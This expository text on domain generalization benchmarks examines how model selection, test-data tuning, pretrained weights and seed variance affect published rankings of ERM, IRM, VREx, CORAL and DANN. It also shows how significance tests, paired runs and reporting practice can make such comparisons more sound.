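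Under concept shift, choosing a different checkpoint raised ERM's score by 18.5 points. That is more than three times the gap between the best and worst of the five methods when all use shifted validation data. DANN also moved from last to first, and CORAL from first to third. Under covariate shift, VREx fell from first to last, but the five scores were within two points of one another and the standard deviations across runs were about 2 to 4 points.

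### Two sets of scores on Coloured MNIST

With settings tuned on the test environment, Krueger and colleagues report 68.7% for VREx, 66.9% for IRM and 17.1% for ERM. With DomainBed's training-environment validation, VREx scores 52.1%, IRM 51.8% and ERM 52.0%.

The test environments also differ. DomainBed uses each of the three environments as the test environment in turn and averages the results, and two of these tests are easy. When the environment with 10% of the colours swapped is held out, the network trains on those with 20% and 90% swapped. Colour then agrees with the label in only 45% of the pooled training images, so even ERM learns shape. When the environment with 20% swapped is held out, colour agrees with the label in 50% of the training images. Only the remaining test, on the environment with 90% swapped, has training data that favour colour.

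Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give the scores for each environment, which makes it possible to separate the effects of selection and averaging.

| Validation data | Method | 10% swapped | 20% swapped | 90% swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Training environments | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Omitted training environments | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
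| Omitted training environments | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Test environment | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| Test environment | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

IRM's lead over ERM nearly disappears when models are selected by training-environment validation instead of test-environment validation. On the environment with 90% swapped, the lead falls from 35 points to 0.1. Averaging scores across the three environments also shrinks the 35-point lead, but only to 12 points. The average also makes failure on one environment look like guessing, because two good scores and one score of 10% average to 52%.

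Tuning on test data also helps ERM, raising its score on the environment with 90% swapped triples from 10% to 30%, so a fair comparison must tune ERM the same way as IRM. CORAL and DANN reach about 29% there even with favourable tuning, which gives them no advantage over ERM. This is expected because red and green are equally common in every environment.

The scores near 50% in the middle rows probably arise because leaving one environment out favours networks that have learned nothing. With two training environments, each trial run trains on only one. If the two have 20% and 90% of their colours swapped, a network that learns the colour rule in one will be wrong about most images in the other, so a network that has learned nothing would look better with a score of 50%. These runs also cannot test the penalties properly, because with one environment VREx's variance is zero, IRM has no second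 environment to compare, and CORAL and DANN have nothing to align.

### DomainBed's search and results

For each method and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and applied all three selection rules to the resulting models. Including repeats, they trained 45,900 networks. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets, then the average recalculated without Coloured MNIST.

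| Validation data | Datasets | ERM | IRM | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | All seven | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| Training environments | Without Coloured MNIST | 69.5 | 68.4 | 69.8 | 68.9 |
| Omitted training environments | All seven | 63.8 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 61.2 |
| Omitted training environments | Without Coloured MNIST | 68.7 | 67.3 | 69.6 | 66.6 |
| Test environment | All seven | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.1 | 68.2 |
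| Test environment | Without Coloured MNIST | 70.7 | 69.0 | 71.0 | 69.8 |

IRM ranks last of the four with training-environment validation and first with test-environment validation. Without Coloured MNIST, it ranks last under both, so its first place depends on that one dataset. None of the nine methods in the study beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule.

Model selection still matters on some of the photographic datasets. On the wildlife photographs in Terra Incognita, test-environment validation raised ERM's score from 47.2% to 52.7%. That gain is larger than any gap between the four methods under either training-environment or test-environment validation. On rotated digits, ERM scored about 98% under all three selection rules.

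ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison. They attribute this to a larger network, stronger image augmentation, careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more training data. The DomainBed set-up also helped risk extrapolation, whose PACS score rose from 71.1% in earlier published work to 85.8% for VREx in DomainBed, 0.1 points above ERM. When a new method beats an older published score, the improvement can therefore come from the training set-up rather than the method.

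### Penalty weight, warm-up and search range

A budget of 20 hyperparameter draws favors ERM over IRM and VREx. An ERM draw succeeds if ordinary settings such as the learning rate are suitable, while an IRM or VREx draw also needs both a suitable penalty weight and a suitable time to raise it.

In the variant of Coloured MNIST where VREx beat chance in only 2% of random draws, about two-thirds of 20-draw searches would find no setting that beats chance. If the search range excludes the useful weights, every search will miss them, however many values the researchers try.

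The 2026 experiments of Liu and colleagues suggest how much hyperparameter search matters for VREx on ordinary photographs. When they averaged over three random hyperparameter settings instead of keeping the best, VREx scored 57.6% on OfficeHome and ERM 65.8%, a gap of 8.2 points. In DomainBed, where a search picked the setting, VREx scored 66.7% and ERM 67.5%, a gap of 0.8 points. One bad setting among the three could account for much of the larger gap, but someone who can do only a few training runs faces the same risk.

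Researchers can also tune a method on one task and test it on another. Krueger and colleagues did this with simulated robots, adding spurious features to the robots' observations. They chose the settings on a task of swinging up a pole, then used them on two others, walking and spinning an object with a finger. VREx outperformed both IRM and ERM on average over ten runs. This is better evidence for VREx than the original Coloured MNIST score because the settings came from another task. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that such tuning works only if the two tasks are closely related.

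### Removing the correlation from the validation data

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, validate on data from the training environments after removing the misleading correlation from that data. They first train a network to predict the environment from an image and its label. On Coloured MNIST, the environments differ in how colour relates to the label, so the network has to extract colour. They then pair each validation image with the image of the other class whose extracted features are most similar. For example, a red image with label 1 is paired with a red image with label 0. Colour no longer predicts the label in the paired set, so a classifier that relies on colour scores about 50%.

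They can balance the training images in the same way. The table gives accuracy on the environment where the correlation reverses. In the CelebA task, the label is whether a person has no beard, and the misleading feature is whether the person is wearing a hat.

| Dataset | What they balanced | ERM | IRM | VREx | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Nothing | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
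| Coloured MNIST | Validation data | 30.7 | 40.1 | 49.9 | 33.2 |
| Coloured MNIST | Validation and training data | 69.7 | 67.6 | 68.3 | 68.0 |
| CelebA | Nothing | 16.8 | 20.4 | 19.2 | 17.7 |
| CelebA | Validation data | 37.4 | 47.4 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
| CelebA | Validation and training data | 61.0 | 65.7 | 61.8 | 60.2 |

On Coloured MNIST, balancing only the validation data puts VREx and IRM ahead of CORAL and ERM, as theory predicts. But the standard errors for VREx and IRM are about 5 points, and no method beats random guessing. On CelebA, CORAL gains as much as IRM and VREx, and the methods' penalties do not explain why.

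Also balancing the training data makes a much larger difference than any penalty. ERM then does about as well as the other methods on Coloured MNIST, because little of the correlation between colour and label remains for IRM or VREx to remove. Like IRM and VREx, however, this approach requires colour to predict the label better in one training environment than in the other. Otherwise, nothing in training would lead the first network to extract colour.

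### Choosing between nearly equal checkpoints

Even within one run, several checkpoints often have almost the same validation accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested whether the quality of the predicted probabilities could help choose between them. They trained ERM, IRM, VREx, CORAL and GroupDRO on PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, with 540 runs in total and 51 checkpoints per run.

Their rule keeps every checkpoint whose validation accuracy on the training environments is within half a percentage point of the best, which left an average of 3.9 candidates per run. It then ranks the candidates on the same validation data by negative log-likelihood, which is high when a model gives the true label a low probability, and by calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

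The rule was developed on PACS and evaluated on the 360 runs from the other two datasets. Compared with picking the highest validation accuracy, it reduced the negative log-likelihood on the unseen environment by 0.030 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.048). Accuracy rose by 0.21 points, but the interval (−0.06 to +0.50) includes zero. Accuracy fell by at least one point in 76 of the 540 runs across all three datasets.

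The accuracy limit is essential. When Liu and colleagues selected models on OfficeHome by calibration error alone, they picked the untrained network, whose accuracy was around 2%, in about 95% of runs. An untrained network assigns low confidence to every prediction and is almost always wrong, so its confidence matches its accuracy.

The effect also varied by method. On PACS, the new rule lowered ERM's average accuracy by 0.7 points and raised VREx's by 0.5. This shifted the difference between them by 1.2 points in VREx's favor, even though the training runs were identical and every chosen checkpoint was within half a point of the best validation accuracy. Many published differences between methods on PACS are smaller than 1.2 points.

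Liu and colleagues also compared validation on the training environments with validation that leaves one environment out, for ERM and VREx. Leaving one out changed accuracy on the unseen environment by at most 0.6 points for either method on OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, but it improved the predicted probabilities in every case. Neither dataset has a deliberately reversed correlation, so the small change in accuracy is consistent with model selection mattering less under covariate shift.

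Averaging the weights of several checkpoints improved accuracy more than choosing between them. In a separate set of 180 OfficeHome runs, averaging with a simplified version of SWAD gave 62.6% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for the highest-accuracy rule and 61.0% for the new rule. The averaged network's accuracy fell to 48.4% unless its normalisation statistics were recomputed from the training images.

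### Test information in search ranges and pretrained weights

Test data can influence tuning even when validation uses only training environments. Yu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that researchers can narrow a search range after seeing which settings work on the test environment. An automatic search within that range then appears to use no test data.

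One study recommends testing each trained model on several unseen environments, because tuning one group of settings to all of them is harder. In its experiments, selecting the model on a single test environment raised accuracy by up to 1.3 points compared with selecting it on validation data from the training environments. Selecting the same model for all three test environments in a group reduced this gain by 35% to 79%, depending on the group.

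Pretrained weights are another source of test information. Most image benchmarks start from a network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. Yu and colleagues compared linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only its final layer, with training the whole network. On the photographs in PACS, linear probing scored 97.7% and full training 97.4%, so the pretrained features already contained nearly everything the task needed. On the sketches, which look much less like ImageNet, linear probing scored 45.9% and full training 77.1%.

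A good score on photographs may therefore be weak evidence of what a method learned from the training environments. Yu and colleagues suggest starting from random weights or from self-supervised weights, which are trained on images without class labels. They reran ten methods, including three of those compared here, with self-supervised weights. The table gives average accuracy over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, NICO++ and DomainNet (nearly 600,000 images in six styles).

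| Network and pretraining | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with class labels | 69.6 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised | 65.7 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| Vision transformer, self-supervised | 71.8 | 71.6 | 71.9 |

The three methods rank in the same order in every row, but the gaps between them vary. CORAL leads ERM by 2.1 points with the self-supervised ResNet-50 and by 0.1 with the vision transformer. On OfficeHome alone, CORAL is 5.3 points ahead of ERM with the ResNet-50 and 0.2 points behind with the transformer. A gain from feature alignment on one network may therefore disappear on another.

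IRM's deficit relative to ERM shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.2, mainly because of DomainNet. There, IRM trailed ERM by 7.0 points in the older results and by 0.2 with the self-supervised ResNet-50. Yu and colleagues also trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet, because the training loss had not converged after 5,000. IRM's poor score in the older results may therefore be partly due to too little training. But the new results also differ in pretraining, learning-rate schedule and number of test environments, so the comparison does not show which change caused the improvement.

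### Large pretrained models under each shift

Li and colleagues tested whether larger pretrained models remove the need for special training methods. They used linear probing on CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and EVA, a vision transformer with a billion parameters. The table gives accuracy averaged over the test environments.

| Model | Coloured MNIST | CelebA, beards and hats | PACS | OfficeHome |
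|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained with ERM | 51.5 | 52.0 | 85.5 | 66.5 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 48.9 | 55.8 | 64.1 | 48.3 |
| CLIP, large vision transformer | 52.5 | 53.8 | 98.4 | 88.3 |
| EVA | 51.3 | 53.6 | 98.7 | 90.7 |

On PACS and OfficeHome, where diversity shift dominates, the two large transformers gained 13 to 24 points over the ResNet-50. They also beat a ResNet-50 trained and tested on the same mix of environments, which scored 96.3% on PACS and 80.4% on OfficeHome. The smaller CLIP model did much worse, so pretraining on captions was not enough by itself to produce these gains.

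The large transformers gained at most 1.8 points on Coloured MNIST and CelebA, where correlation shift dominates. As in DomainBed, an average near 52% on Coloured MNIST is consistent with a model doing well in two environments and failing in the one where the correlation reverses.

The two results have different explanations. A model pretrained on a huge range of images has probably seen many drawings and paintings, so the held-out style in PACS may not be new to it. This exposure helps in practice, but it also gives the model the kind of information about the test data that concerns Yu and colleagues. Under correlation shift, better features make both the beard and the hat easier to recognise, but the hat still predicts the training labels better. The final layer learns from those labels, so it can learn the same misleading rule.

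The models in this experiment date from 2022 or earlier. Much larger ones now exist, but greater size does not change which features predict the training labels. Using a pretrained model without training it on the biased data might avoid the problem, because it would not learn the link between hats and beards from those images.

There is less evidence about adding the four penalties to pretrained models. IRM's average score was within a point of ERM's with the self-supervised vision transformer and with the frozen network in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*. But both comparisons used mainly diversity-shift datasets, so they do not show whether IRM or VREx could help keep a large pretrained model from relying on a misleading feature.

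Balancing the training and validation images helped under correlation shift. A ResNet-50 with balanced data averaged 71.2% on Coloured MNIST and 66.1% on CelebA, compared with 51.3% and 53.6% for the billion-parameter EVA. On PACS, which had no strong correlation to remove, the balanced ResNet-50 scored 84.8%, versus 85.5% for ordinary ERM.

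## How seed variance limits what a small table can show

The scores from two runs of the same method on the same data can differ more than the scores from two different methods. Published tables for IRM, VREx, CORAL and DANN usually average three to ten runs, so chance accounts for some of their rankings.

### What varies between runs

A training run starts from random initial weights and takes the examples in a random order. The split between training and validation data and the hyperparameters tried in a search may also be random. Changing the seed changes all of these random choices.

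Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measured seed variance by training a small network with 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs in ten classes. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Over 500 seeds, accuracy stopped rising after about 25 passes through the data, but the standard deviation stayed near 0.2 points with further training.

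Picard warns that researchers can unintentionally search for lucky seeds, because every small change they try during development is also a new random draw. The best of ten runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. That adds about 0.35 points on CIFAR-10, but 6 points on a test with a standard deviation of 4.

The CIFAR-10 test images resemble the training images. Scores can vary much more when the test data differ from the training data. Gui and colleagues (2022) reported that ERM scored 92.60% on Motif graphs with familiar bases, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points. On graphs with a new base, the same checkpoints averaged 69.97%, with a standard deviation of 1.94 points. The networks all learned the training task equally well, but the training data did not determine how they would respond to an unfamiliar base.

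Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole DomainBed study three times, with new hyperparameter draws, initial weights and data splits each time, to rule out a method winning only because of a lucky random search. The GOOD leaderboard instead reports ten runs with one chosen set of hyperparameters, so its standard deviations don't include variation from the hyperparameter search.

That omission can matter more than the number of runs. Suppose a method's score has a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds and 2 points between searches. Ten seeds with the settings from one search would give a standard error of 0.3, but the true uncertainty would be 2.0 because all ten runs share the same settings. Three complete repetitions, each with its own search, would reduce it to 1.3.

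### Standard deviations and standard errors

GOOD reports standard deviations, while DomainBed and OoD-Bench report standard errors. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so the same runs look more precise in DomainBed's format. For example, three runs that score 84, 86 and 88 have a standard deviation of 2.0 and a standard error of 1.2. ERM's 59.2 (2.3) on HIV-size in GOOD has a standard error of 0.7, and IRM's 84.4 ± 1.1 on PACS in DomainBed has a standard deviation of 1.9.

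Three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. If their standard deviation is 1 point and scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.5 to 6.3 points. With ten runs, it is 0.7 to 1.8 points.

A standard error estimated from a few runs is itself uncertain, so a significance test requires a larger gap. On DomainNet, with validation on the training environments, DomainBed gives accuracies of 41.2 ± 0.2% for ERM and 35.7 ± 1.9% for IRM. The gap of 5.5 points is 2.9 standard errors, which would be convincing with many runs. With only three, equally good methods would produce a gap of at least 2.9 standard errors about 10% of the time.

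### The GOOD paper and its later leaderboard

GOOD is one of the few benchmarks with two sets of results for the same methods on the same splits. In 2022, Gui and colleagues tried three to eight settings for each method on each split, varying only one or two hyperparameters specific to that method. The leaderboard results come from a wider search, in which settings were chosen by their average over three runs. The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets.

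| Split and results | ERM | IRM | VREx | CORAL | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif-basis, covariate, 2022 | 68.7 (3.4) | 70.7 (3.2) | 71.5 (2.8) | 68.9 (3.6) | 65.5 (5.4) |
| Motif-basis, covariate, leaderboard | 63.8 (10.4) | 59.9 (11.5) | 66.5 (4.0) | 66.2 (9.0) | 51.5 (7.3) |
| HIV-size, covariate, 2022 | 59.9 (2.9) | 59.0 (2.7) | 58.5 (2.2) | 60.1 (3.5) | 58.7 (1.8) |
| HIV-size, covariate, leaderboard | 59.2 (2.3) | 59.9 (1.6) | 58.5 (2.3) | 59.4 (2.9) | 62.4 (2.7) |
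| SST2-length, concept, 2022 | 72.4 (0.5) | 77.5 (0.7) | 73.2 (0.5) | 72.3 (0.5) | 76.0 (1.5) |
| SST2-length, concept, leaderboard | 72.9 (1.1) | 77.5 (2.4) | 72.9 (1.0) | 73.0 (0.5) | 74.1 (1.5) |

Between the 2022 results and the leaderboard, IRM drops from second to fourth of the five methods on Motif-basis, and DANN moves from 1.3 points below ERM to 3.2 above it on HIV-size. IRM's lead on SST2 changes little, from 5.0 points to 4.5.

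Seeds alone probably do not explain the changes on Motif-basis. ERM has no penalty to tune, yet its standard deviation tripled. If both figures come from ten runs, chance would produce such a large change less than 1% of the time, so some shared training setting probably changed too. (The 2022 paper gives the number of runs as ten in one place and as three to ten in another.)

All five methods also scored lower on Motif-basis after the wider search. The validation graphs are built on a star and the test graphs on a path, so settings that suit the validation graphs may not suit the test graphs.

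Across all 20 graph-level splits, both sets of results show one of the four methods above or below ERM in 77 cases. The two sets agree on the direction in 44 of these cases (57%), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Testing four gaps

Welch's t-test compares the gap between two means with its standard error, without assuming that both methods vary equally:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

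Here s is the standard deviation and n is the number of runs. With ten runs per method, t is significant at the 5% level if its absolute value exceeds about 2.1 or 2.2. Equally good methods would produce a value that large less than 5% of the time. The table shows the test results for scores from the GOOD leaderboard.

| Comparison with ERM | Gap in points | 95% interval | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| VREx, Motif-basis, covariate | +2.7 | −5.0 to +10.4 | 0.8 |
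| DANN, Motif-basis, covariate | −12.3 | −20.7 to −3.8 | −3.1 |
| IRM, SST2-length, concept | +4.5 | +2.7 to +6.3 | 5.5 |
| IRM, SST2-length, covariate | +0.2 | −0.9 to +1.3 | 0.4 |

VREx had the highest score of the five on Motif-basis, but the data are compatible with anything from 5 points worse than ERM to 10 points better. The result for IRM under covariate shift isn't significant either, but it is much more informative because its interval is narrow enough to rule out a gain of more than 1.3 points.

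These tests cover only the variation between runs with the same settings. DANN's deficit on Motif-basis is unlikely to be due to seed variance, but it was only 3.2 points in 2022, and DANN led in Niv and Rabin's rerun.

### A flip needs its own test

IRM's lead on SST2 is significant under concept shift but not under covariate shift. A lead can miss significance just because the runs vary more, so this difference alone does not prove that the type of shift matters.

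On Motif-basis, IRM trails ERM by 3.9 points under covariate shift (t = −0.8) and by 0.9 points under concept shift (t = −2.8). Only the smaller gap is significant, partly because ERM's standard deviation is 15 times larger under covariate shift. The difference in significance is therefore not evidence that IRM does harm only under concept shift.

A claim that a method's advantage depends on the shift is a claim about an interaction, which is the difference between two gaps. It needs a test of that difference:

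t = (gap under concept shift − gap under covariate shift) / √(SE² of the first gap + SE² of the second gap)

| Method and feature | Gap to ERM, covariate | Gap to ERM, concept | Difference | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, SST2-length | +0.2 | +4.5 | +4.3 | 4.4 |
| CORAL, PCBA-size | +0.1 | +1.3 | +1.2 | 3.9 |
| DANN, Motif-basis | −12.3 | +0.1 | +12.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM, Motif-basis | −3.9 | −0.9 | +2.9 | 0.6 |
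| VREx, Motif-basis | +2.7 | 0.0 | −2.7 | −0.8 |
| DANN, HIV-size | +3.2 | +3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first row supports the expectation that IRM helps under concept shift. The second and third rows go against the expectation for feature alignment, since CORAL and DANN both do better relative to ERM under concept shift. On PCBA, average precision, a score that rewards ranking the active molecules first, rises from 15.6 with ERM to 16.9 with CORAL. CORAL also led ERM by 0.8 points on that split in 2022.

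A reversal requires a method to beat ERM under one shift and lose to it under the other, with both gaps too large to attribute to chance. An interaction can be significant without meeting this standard. None of the four methods shows a reversal for any of the ten features in the leaderboard's graph-level tasks.

On Motif-basis, IRM leads DANN by 8.4 points under covariate shift but trails it by 1.1 points under concept shift, the opposite of what theory suggests. The 1.1-point gap is significant, but the 8.4-point gap is not (p = 0.07). Such reversals are easy to find because two methods that are equally good on both splits will rank in a different order on each split half the time.

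### How many runs a comparison needs

Even equally good methods will usually appear in a clear order. For five such methods, the expected gap between the best and worst average is:

expected gap ≈ 2.33 · s / √n

If five methods have the same true accuracy on a noisy split, and each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds, the expected gap between the highest and lowest three-seed averages is about 5.4 points. With ten seeds, it is 2.9. A table can therefore show a difference of several points between methods that perform equally well.

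The number of runs needed to confirm a real gap depends on its size relative to the noise. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, each method needs about:

n ≈ 7.85 · (s₁² + s₂²) / gap²

Halving a gap quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. Detecting VREx's 2.7-point lead on Motif-basis, where s₁ is 4.04 and s₂ is 10.36, would take roughly 130 runs per method. With the ten runs on the leaderboard, the chance of detecting a true gap of that size was only about one in nine. Detecting IRM's 4.5-point lead on SST2 would take about five runs per method, because the gap is larger and the scores vary much less.

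With too few runs, the gaps that reach significance are also exaggerated. With ten runs per method, VREx's lead on Motif-basis would have needed to be at least 7.7 points to reach significance. If the true lead is 2.7 points, any significant lead found in a study of this size will be at least 2.8 times the true one.

If all the standard deviations are equal, detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting a simple gap of the same size. Each method needs twice as many runs on each split, and there are two splits instead of one.

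### Seventy-nine comparisons at once

The leaderboard's graph-level tasks allow 79 comparisons between ERM and the four methods. Chance alone would make about four of them significant at the 5% level. Ten are significant, so some of the differences are real, but the test does not show which ones.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons. Here the threshold becomes about 0.0006, and four differences pass it:

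| Method | Split | Score | ERM's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | SST2-length, concept | 77.5% accuracy | 72.9% |
| CORAL | PCBA-size, concept | 16.9 average precision | 15.6 |
| IRM | ZINC-scaffold, covariate | 0.216 error | 0.180 |
| IRM | ZINC-size, covariate | 0.698 error | 0.232 |

The correction is strict, so a difference that fails it may still be real. DANN's two gains on HIV-size have p-values of about 0.01 and 0.02, which would justify a new set of runs. By contrast, VREx's score is within 1.1 standard errors of ERM's on all 20 splits, despite its many wins in 2022.

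The 2022 results provide a rough check on these tests. Of the ten leaderboard differences that are significant at the 5% level, eight had the same direction in 2022. Among the other 67 comparisons, the direction agreed in 36, or 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

One of the two exceptions is IRM's failure on ZINC-size, even though that leaderboard result passes the strictest threshold. In 2022, IRM's error there was 0.240, slightly better than ERM's 0.243. The leaderboard result is too large to blame on seeds, but it may reflect the chosen settings more than the method, and running more seeds with the same settings would not show this.

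Counting wins still leaves the problem of multiple comparisons. On the leaderboard, CORAL scores above ERM on 15 of the 20 splits. If the splits were independent, a method no better or worse than ERM would have a record at least this lopsided about 4% of the time. Among four such methods, at least one would have such a record about 15% of the time. In the 2022 results, CORAL beat ERM on only 11 of the 20 splits.

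The win counts also show little sign that the two families suit different shifts:

| Method | Wins over ERM, covariate | Wins over ERM, concept |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 5 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
| VREx | 4 of 10 | 5 of 9 |
| CORAL | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| DANN | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The missing comparisons are IRM's failed training on the concept split of HIV-size and an exact tie between VREx and ERM on SST2.

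### Pairing the runs

Researchers can sometimes compare two methods more precisely with the same number of runs by pairing the runs. They give both methods the same initial weights, data order and split, then analyse the difference within each pair. If a split is hard for both methods, that difficulty cancels out in the difference.

Suppose ERM scores 60, 64 and 68 with three seeds, and VREx scores 61.5, 65 and 69.5 with the same seeds. If we ignore the shared seeds, the average gap is 1.3 points with a standard error of 3.3, so it could easily be noise. But when we compare runs with the same seed, VREx leads by 1.5, 1.0 and 1.5 points. The standard error of the average lead is then less than 0.2, and the gap is significant even with three seeds.

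The benefit of pairing depends on how strongly the paired scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, confirming VREx's lead on Motif-basis would take about 86 pairs instead of 130 separate runs per method. With no correlation, pairing would save no runs. Using the same seed number does not guarantee a correlation. DANN, for example, has an extra classifier to initialise, which can change all the random numbers that follow. Researchers therefore have to store the shared weights and data order or generate them separately.

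The GOOD tables give only means and standard deviations. A paired test needs the individual scores, so readers cannot run one even if the runs shared seeds.

### Stable and unstable ranks in studies from 2026

Individual scores can also show which parts of a ranking are stable. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods for data that combine several sources, such as video and sound. The nine include ERM but not IRM, VREx, CORAL or DANN, though one method uses DANN's gradient reversal. In one test, networks had to recognise seven actions performed by humans, animals or cartoon characters, with one of these groups held out.

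The table ranks five of the nine methods separately for each seed.

| Method | Mean accuracy (standard deviation) | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOOSA | 70.95 (1.26) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| SimMMDG | 70.81 (1.13) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| CMRF | 69.35 (1.54) | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| ERM | 68.93 (1.59) | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| NEL | 67.94 (1.80) | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The same two methods ranked in the top two with every seed and NEL always ranked last, but the middle ranks changed. Dong and colleagues conclude that small differences in rank mostly reflect noise. They also note that the best method's 2-point lead over ERM is about the size of the standard deviations.

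The ends of the ranking are more stable than those standard deviations suggest. The gap between the best and worst methods was 3.0 points, and nine equally good methods with the same variation would show an average gap of 2.6. But the same two methods took the top two places with all three seeds, which would happen in only about one in 1,300 studies if the order were random. This is possibly because a seed tends to raise or lower all the methods together, which would increase each method's standard deviation without changing the order. Pairing helps in this case.

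A ranking that holds across seeds can still change with the network. When Dong and colleagues repeated the test on five of the methods using transformer networks, MOOSA fell from first of the five to fourth, and ERM rose from last to third.

Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, compared the sources of instability directly. They ranked seven anomaly detection algorithms on 690 datasets. They then varied one part of the benchmark at a time, making 100 random choices of datasets, hyperparameters, seeds or scoring measure. For each part, they calculated the standard deviation of each algorithm's rank and averaged it over the seven.

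Hyperparameters and the choice of datasets changed the ranks far more than seeds did. Across all the settings tried, five of the seven algorithms came first more than 10% of the time. For any of these five, trying at most eight random settings was enough to find one where it came first. Of the other two, one came first in only one of 1,016 settings, and the other never did.

The small effect of seeds may not carry over to neural networks, because several of the seven algorithms, such as nearest neighbours, involve no random training for a seed to change. The warning about hyperparameters probably does carry over, since Klüttermann and colleagues expect deep networks to be more sensitive to hyperparameters than the simple algorithms they tested.

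One recommendation is to use at least 200 datasets for a reliable ranking, far more than any benchmark of the four methods discussed here includes. Even if a method beat ERM on all four of OoD-Bench's diversity-shift datasets, a test that counts wins and losses would give a p-value of 0.125. The smallest result that reaches the 5% level is six wins out of six. More seeds would make each score more precise, but would not show how the methods perform on other datasets with the same kind of shift.

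### Baseline scores copied from older papers

Papers outside graph learning reprint scores too. For one set of experiments, Yeom and colleagues took all the baseline scores, including those for ERM, IRM, CORAL and DANN, from a 2022 study. Copying saves computing time, and it can be fairer than rerunning a baseline badly.

Comparing a new method with a baseline from another study also removes some of the safeguards described above. Runs from different studies can't share weights or data order, and their software and training settings may differ. If the original baseline had an unlucky set of seeds, every new method compared with it gains the same advantage.

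Large gaps are less vulnerable to these problems. In the copied results, the number of examples per class varies between environments. On the Terra Incognita version, DANN scores 68.7 ± 0.9 and ERM 75.3 ± 0.3. This 6.6-point gap is far outside the noise whether the ± values are standard deviations or standard errors. It also fits the theory that alignment forces errors when class frequencies differ, although CORAL, at 76.4 ± 0.5, shows no such loss.

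Small gaps without error bars are much harder to judge. Yeom and colleagues report an average of 73.0% for their own method across four standard image datasets and 72.6% for the next best, with no measure of spread. If both methods varied as much as ERM did in DomainBed, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.3 points, so a 0.4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

### What a sound table reports

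A table should show how many runs each score averages, what changed between them, and whether the figure after the mean is a standard deviation or a standard error. Picard recommends adding the lowest and highest scores, which would show whether a large standard deviation comes from one failed run. Publishing every score with its seed is better still, because readers can then calculate these figures themselves and run paired tests.

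The most useful number for a comparison is the gap to ERM, reported with its interval. For IRM on SST2, "4.5 points, 95% interval 2.7 to 6.3, ten runs each" is much more informative than two means with the better one in bold. A paper that claims the type of shift changes the result should report the difference between the two gaps in the same way. It should also state how many methods and splits it compared, so that readers can judge how many significant results to expect by chance.

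Repeated runs should include the hyperparameter search as well as the training. Repeating the whole search, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did, takes a lot of compute, so a study with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between more seeds, more searches and more datasets. A small pilot study can guide that choice by showing which of them changes the scores most. Researchers who copy baseline scores from another paper should mark them in the table and rerun at least ERM in their own set-up, to show how much of their method's lead the set-up could explain.
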